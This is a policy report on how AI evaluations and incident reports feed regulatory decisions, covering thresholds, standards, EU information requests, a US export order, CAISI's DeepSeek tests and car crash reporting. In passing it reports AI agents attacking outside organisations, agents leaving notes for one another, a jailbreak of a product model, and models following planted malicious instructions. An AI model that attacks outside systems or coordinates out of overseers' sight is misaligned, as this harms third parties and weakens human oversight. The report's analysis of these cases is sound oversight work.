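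Relying on a few evaluators is risky even if all of them are fair, because one evaluator's mistakes can affect many evaluations. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in misconfigured tests built by a single evaluation partner. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, studied agents at four developers and investigated the Hugging Face attack, so a blind spot in its methods could affect much of what governments know about misbehaving agents. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and says it is in early talks with others. Using more evaluators would help, but it would also give a developer more chances to pick a lenient one, unless someone else chooses.

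Of the two problems, dependence on goodwill seems worse, because a rival team can correct biased evaluators if their evidence is available, but may have no evidence to check if a developer withdraws access. A regulator could reduce this dependence by choosing the evaluator and obtaining the unredacted report in confidence. Anthropic's stated reason for the November redactions was that the information could help other developers, which is a much weaker reason to withhold it from a government agency that can keep it confidential.

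## How findings become regulatory decisions

Even after an agency has chosen its own evaluator and read the unredacted report, it still needs legal means to make a developer act on the findings. Lawmakers can set a threshold in advance, adopt a technical standard, or require the developer to argue in writing that its system is acceptable. Agencies can open an inquiry or restrict a model. These options require different evidence, and companies can game or challenge all of them.

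### Thresholds fixed in advance

An if-then rule sets the response to a finding in advance. For example, a developer might promise that if a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the developer will not release the model until it has blocked such requests and secured the weights against theft. Large developers' safety frameworks consist mostly of such promises, and SB 53 requires these developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk.

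A threshold rule needs a measurement that tracks the danger, a cut-off, and a response that works. Its main advantage is that people can debate the cut-off before a product's revenue depends on it. But the developer usually does the measuring. It can stop improving its test methods once the score is comfortably low, or it can describe the result loosely, as Anthropic did when it reported how much AI was speeding up its research.

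A developer can also repeat the test. Suppose the cut-off is 50 points, the model's true ability is 52, and each test has a standard error of five points. The model would score below the cut-off on a single test 34% of the time. If the developer ran three tests and reported only the lowest score, that score would be below the cut-off 72% of the time. The rule therefore has to state how many runs count and how to combine them.

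Companies can change their own rules. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI can relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. A legislature can prevent this by putting the threshold into law, but it will be slow to correct a bad one. Thresholds also don't cover dangers that nobody listed. A threshold for hacking skill, for example, would not have helped OpenAI decide what to do when its agents began leaving notes for one another.

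### Legal duties to test

A technical standard is an agreed written specification, usually from a standards body. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a provider meets its duties if it follows the official European standard that covers them. Auditors can check whether it followed the standard fairly cheaply, by comparing what it did with what the standard requires. However, a provider can follow every clause and still run an uninformative test, and its own engineers may have helped write the standard.

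Standards also take years. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the new date depended on whether the standards and the bodies that assess compliance were ready.

Article 55 of the Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, point out that the Act offers little guidance on how to do this. It is also hard for a protocol to be both standardised and state of the art, because by the time experts have standardised it, the best testers have often moved on to another.

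El Filali and Bedar find that US agencies also leave the required level of evidence undefined. NIST's voluntary risk management framework calls for documented test sets and metrics but does not define how much evaluation is enough. Guidance from the Food and Drug Administration bases the evidence needed for an AI model on how a company wants to use it, and sets no fixed performance threshold.

There is a good case for leaving detailed evaluation rules out of the EU's AI Act. Evaluation is technical, changes fast and depends on how each system is built, so such rules would soon be out of date. MMLU, a set of exam questions, was once the usual measure of a model's professional knowledge, but leading models now answer nearly all of the questions correctly. If the EU had written MMLU into the Act in 2024, developers would still have to report a score that barely distinguishes one leading model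 from another. Developers can also train their models to do well on a fixed public test.

The argument against restraint is that it lets the companies being tested define good evaluation while experts still disagree about what it is. Each developer can choose a protocol that suits its model, and officials then cannot compare the results. Enforcement is also harder. To fine a company for a poor evaluation, the Commission would have to show that the protocol was not standardised or not state of the art, and the company could reply that nobody had published a list of protocols that were both.

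The argument for restraint justifies leaving open the choice of test, but not what the test must establish. A law could let developers pick their benchmarks and still require evidence that the tasks represent the risk, that the testers tried hard, and that the result holds for the product on sale. The EU's Code of Practice partly does this by calling for internal and external validity, but only its signatories have promised to follow it.

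### The OECD.AI roadmap

*A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI policy website that gives its authors' own views, argues that countries with different laws could share the same tests. One country could make a test compulsory and another could leave it voluntary, and a developer would only have to run it once. The post recommends five steps:

1. Standardise evaluations, but adapt them to different languages, cultures and uses.
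2. Test systems throughout their life, including after release.
3. Train qualified examiners and find ways to explain results to businesses and the people affected, while protecting companies' confidential information.
4. Match the tests to each organisation's role, since a company that builds a model and one that adapts it for customers need to check different things.
5. Develop the tests through a process that includes industry, governments, academics and civil society, and that builds on the work of existing institutes and standards bodies.

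Sharing tests is a sensible aim, and the post counts 11 jurisdictions with an AI safety institute or similar body that could help. But the roadmap does not say who would carry out or pay for any of the steps, and it sets no deadlines. It also does not address the conflict in its third step between explaining results and protecting confidential information, which limited what METR could publish in November.

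### The validity case

Regulators in some industries require companies to argue in writing that a system is acceptable. British nuclear operators, for example, must produce a "safety case" for their plants. The company carries the burden of proof, and the regulator looks for gaps in the argument. Anthropic's Risk Report, with its eight supporting claims, is an informal version of a safety case.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, which three researchers at Ashoka University in India first posted in August 2026, proposes a "Validity Case" for AI systems that make claims about people. Its main example is an employer whose model predicts whether applicants would stay in a job for a year. Managers treat a low score as a sign of poor diligence, and the employer wants to reject low scorers automatically.

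The employer claims that the model predicts retention, that low scorers lack diligence, and that rejecting them would improve recruitment. Its evidence is that the model was accurate for people the employer had already hired. This supports only the first claim, and only for applicants who resemble past employees. People also leave jobs because of bad working conditions or better offers, so retention is a poor measure of diligence.

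In a Validity Case, the institution would have to answer seven questions:

- What claim will support the decision?
- Do the observations support that claim?
- What could undermine the inference?
- Why does the evidence apply in this setting?
- How much reliance does it justify?
- Who must answer a challenge?
- What would change the answer later?

An assessor would then reach one of four findings.

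| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| The claim has no defensible meaning | Reformulate or withdraw it |
| The claim is meaningful, but the evidence is insufficient | Get better evidence, narrow the use or do not rely on the claim |
| The evidence supports a limited use | Permit only that use, and monitor it |
| The evidence contradicts the claim, or a key assumption fails | Suspend reliance, investigate and reconsider past decisions |

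In the hiring example, the employer would have to withdraw the claim about diligence. It could not reject anyone automatically until it had evidence about the whole applicant pool and the policy's effects.

The paper also warns assessors against letting an average hide a serious weakness. It cites a study of 1,298 people in which language models did well on medical scenarios when tested alone, but people using them identified the relevant conditions less accurately than people using their ordinary resources. Averaging the two results would hide how poorly people did with the models' help, which is the result that matters to patients.

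The Validity Case was not designed for frontier models, but its intermediate findings would be useful for them. An assessor could have decided in June that Anthropic's evidence supported Fable 5 for most uses but not for writing exploits for unverified users. Anthropic could then have restricted that use and kept selling the product, if it could make the restriction work.

A company can game a written argument by choosing convenient claims and surrounding weak evidence with extensive documentation. The researchers acknowledge that a completed template provides no assurance and nobody has tested whether different assessors would reach consistent findings. A regulator could reduce the problem by paying a second team to write the strongest case against the system.

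### The EU's requests for information

An inquiry needs much less evidence than a finding of fault, because its purpose is to collect evidence. Christoph describes three powers that the EU's AI Office gained on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information from a provider. If these are insufficient, or if the AI Act's panel of independent scientists raises an alert, it can evaluate the model itself. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the provider to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

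The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of the most capable models received additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, did not name the recipients. She said the requests left out some providers because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

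In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Euronews, as relayed by Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, both companies had volunteered documents about their agents' attacks on outside organisations, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and so sent formal requests. It is unclear whether these requests were part of the August batch.

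The companies' own disclosures of incidents are therefore the only evidence publicly known to have influenced the requests. No published evaluation appears to have prompted them. The incidents may have affected the timing and the questions more than the decision to send the requests. The August requests covered copyright as well as security, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, and copyright had nothing to do with the attacks. Christoph had suggested in May that the office begin with routine requests to every company that had signed the Code of Practice.

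A company can frustrate an inquiry by answering narrowly or by sending far more documents than officials can read. The unit with these powers has 36 people, according to The Next Web. Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act's exemption for research and testing puts the attacks outside the office's authority.

If a provider's answers are poor, the office can examine the model itself. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand any level of access that a provider gives its own employees, including access to the weights. Providers must grant this access, whereas Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily. The office can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. When it appoints outside experts, it must consider their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months.

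The regulation also lets the Commission impose an urgent restriction before formal proceedings begin. It needs to show a risk of serious damage and make a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act, meaning that the evidence establishes a breach unless the provider rebuts it. This emergency standard is fairly low. In ordinary proceedings that could lead to a fine, the provider has at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings and can see the documents cited in them, except for confidential passages.

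Many inquiries may end in a deal, in which the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk and the Commission makes them binding and closes the matter. A deal can improve safety quickly, but a company may offer vague promises to avoid a finding against it, and other developers may never learn what the Commission thought of the evidence.

### The grounds for the June export order

The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence. Just Security notes that the department had regularly sent such letters about semiconductors and chip-making equipment for China. Because the process involves no hearing or published findings, it is fast but gives outsiders little chance to test the evidence.

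Public accounts give different grounds for the order. Anthropic understood that it was about a jailbreak. The letter itself cited possible use of the models by military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia, according to a Reuters report summarised in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When asked whether his own bureau had done the analysis, he said that was CAISI's job, S&P Global reported.

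No such evaluation is public. Anthropic reported that CAISI viewed the safeguards favourably. That does not necessarily contradict Kessler, because officials may think that a hostile intelligence service would get past even very good safeguards.

The way the department lifted the order supports this reading. In late June it first let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, after assessing what Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports as "diversion risks". Mythos 5 has weaker safeguards than Fable 5, which suggests that officials cared about who could use the underlying model, not only about the strength of the safeguards. If so, a jailbreak of Fable 5 would matter because it could give the general public abilities meant for vetted organisations.

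Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick again referred to diversion risks when he withdrew the remaining controls, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then Anthropic had added a classifier and promised to work with the government on protocols for future releases. Nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether the classifier or the promise led to the withdrawal, so the next developer in this position won't know whether to improve its safeguards or its relations with the department.

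Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, the same standard would halt nearly all new releases by every leading developer. This objection is strong if the order was based on the jailbreak, but weaker if it was based on the fear of foreign military use. A company that doesn't know which ground the government relied on has to rebut both.

Governments can also abuse restrictions imposed on secret grounds. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignored the voluntary testing framework. Developers that submit their models under this threat may not regard the framework as voluntary.

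### The 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

The best-known restrictions on the Chinese developer DeepSeek came before the US government published its detailed evaluation of the company's models. CAISI released the evaluation on 30 September 2025, after the administration had directed it, in the AI Action Plan, to study Chinese models. The evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with American ones on 19 benchmarks.

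In the security tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with. With a common jailbreak, the same model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

Between January and March 2025, before the evaluation, Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app over its handling of personal data, Texas and Australia banned it from government devices, and parts of the Commerce Department told their own staff not to use it. The evaluation therefore cannot have been evidence for any of these decisions. The main concerns were where users' data went and who could obtain it, which tests of a model's behaviour do not measure.

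The evaluation is more useful for procurement. An agency choosing a model to read its email should give the hijacking result a lot of weight. The jailbreak result is a weaker guide to what determined criminals could do, since they can download DeepSeek's models and train the safeguards away.

DeepSeek could reasonably object that CAISI, which evaluated its models, belonged to a department that promotes American industry. Lutnick presented the evaluation as proof that relying on foreign AI is dangerous and short-sighted, but tests of three models from one company cannot establish that. Unlike with the Fable 5 order, other researchers can check the numbers even if they distrust the motive, because CAISI published its methods and results in some detail.

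### Crash reports on automated cars

American car regulators have several years of experience acting on incident reports. In June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems and advanced driver assistance, and originally gave them one day to report the most serious ones.

A sufficiently serious crash was reportable if a driver-assistance system had been in use within 30 seconds of the impact. The company did not have to decide whether the system had caused the crash. Under California's deception test, by contrast, AI developers must make that kind of judgement before they report.

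The car reports led to action in several ways:

- In May 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation of Waymo's driverless taxis after 22 reports of collisions with objects such as gates and chains, or of apparent traffic violations. Waymo had updated its software by the end of the year, and in May 2025 it issued a formal recall covering 1,212 vehicles.
- In October 2024, four crash reports were enough for NHTSA to investigate how Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software coped with poor visibility. The investigation covered about 2.4 million cars.
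- General Motors' driverless car company, Cruise, left out of its reports that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. It agreed in 2024 to pay a penalty of $1.5 million. NHTSA could penalise the incomplete reports without proving that the car's design was defective.

Crash reports also helped NHTSA check a remedy. The agency began investigating Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021 because of 11 crashes at emergency scenes, most of which happened before the reporting order. It reviewed 956 crashes, and Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023. Four months later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, partly because cars with the updated software were still crashing.

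The data have serious gaps. NHTSA found that Tesla mostly learned of crashes in which an airbag or similar device had gone off, and only 18% of crashes reported to the police in 2021 involved airbags. A company whose cars send back more information will therefore report more crashes. The order also does not require companies to report the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit after Tesla submitted many reports months late.

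Four incident reports were poor evidence of how dangerous the vehicle software was, but they gave the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) good reason to investigate. NHTSA could then demand records, and the threat of a mandatory recall gave companies an incentive to fix defects themselves. An AI agency without similar powers could do little with the incident reports it received. Even with them, it could not recall a model that people had already downloaded, a problem NHTSA doesn't have.

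### Combining tests and incidents

Officials often have both a test result and an incident that seem to support the same conclusion. They can combine the two using the odds form of Bayes' rule. The numbers in the following example are illustrative.

Suppose tests lead an official to estimate a 10% chance that a hazard is real, such as a model's tendency to attack outside systems when it gets stuck. Then a customer reports such an attack. The official thinks the chance of receiving such a report within a year was 30% if the hazard is real and 5% if it is not, because a criminal or a faulty set-up can produce a similar incident. The report is therefore six times as likely if the hazard is real.

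new odds = old odds × (30% / 5%)

A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by six gives 6 to 9, which is a probability of 40%.

The result depends heavily on the factor of six, which may be little more than a guess. The probability would be 25% with a factor of three and 57% with a factor of 12. Investigators can estimate the factor better by replaying the incident with and without the suspected cause. A year with no report would lower the probability only from 10% to about 7.6%, because the official would probably have received no report even if the hazard were real.

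Now suppose the incident happened in the developer's own test programme, and the testers had already taken it into account when they arrived at 10%. An official who multiplies the odds by six again gets 40%, but the correct figure is still 10%. If the official then finds the same event in an incident database and counts it as another report, the odds become 36 to 9, or 80%, even though the official has learned nothing new.

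The incident might still add something the testers had not considered, such as evidence that the model continued after a stranger objected. The official should ask how much more likely that detail is if the hazard is real than if it is not, given what the tests had already shown. If it is 1.5 times as likely, the probability of the hazard rises from 10% to 14%. An official whose comparison of costs and benefits favours a restriction above 25% would correctly decide against one at 14%, but an estimate of 40% would have led them to impose it wrongly.

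Officials could easily count the same evidence twice in the cases from 2026. The attack on Hugging Face began in a hacking evaluation, and AISI's July exercise produced both test results and an incident report. Before combining evidence, officials should trace each item back to the model runs it came from.

### Evidence for each decision

The table shows what officials could draw on in late 2026 for each kind of decision and what they would still need.

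| Decision | Evidence available | What is missing | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix an if-then threshold | Capability scores and developers' published frameworks | Evidence that the score tracks real harm, and rules for running the test | Government AI institutes and standards bodies |
| Define a legal duty to test | Reviews of flaws in existing benchmarks | Agreed minimum evidence that a test is valid | The AI Office and NIST, with outside measurement experts |
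| Accept a developer's safety argument | Risk reports, system cards and outside reviews | Withheld examples and a written case against the system | The developer, in confidence, and an evaluator the regulator chooses |
| Open an inquiry | Companies' disclosures, outside research and news reports | Incidents that the company missed or kept quiet | Victims, employees and operators of the affected systems |
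| Restrict a model | Safeguard tests and intelligence about likely misusers | A comparison with other available models, and evidence that the restriction would reduce harm | CAISI, AISI and intelligence agencies |
| Accept a remedy or lift a restriction | Tests of the new safeguards | Incidents since the change, with the amount of use | The developer, with an outside evaluator checking the figures |
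| Impose a penalty | Late or incomplete reports | Original logs and records of who knew what | The developer, under a legal order, and the victims' own systems |
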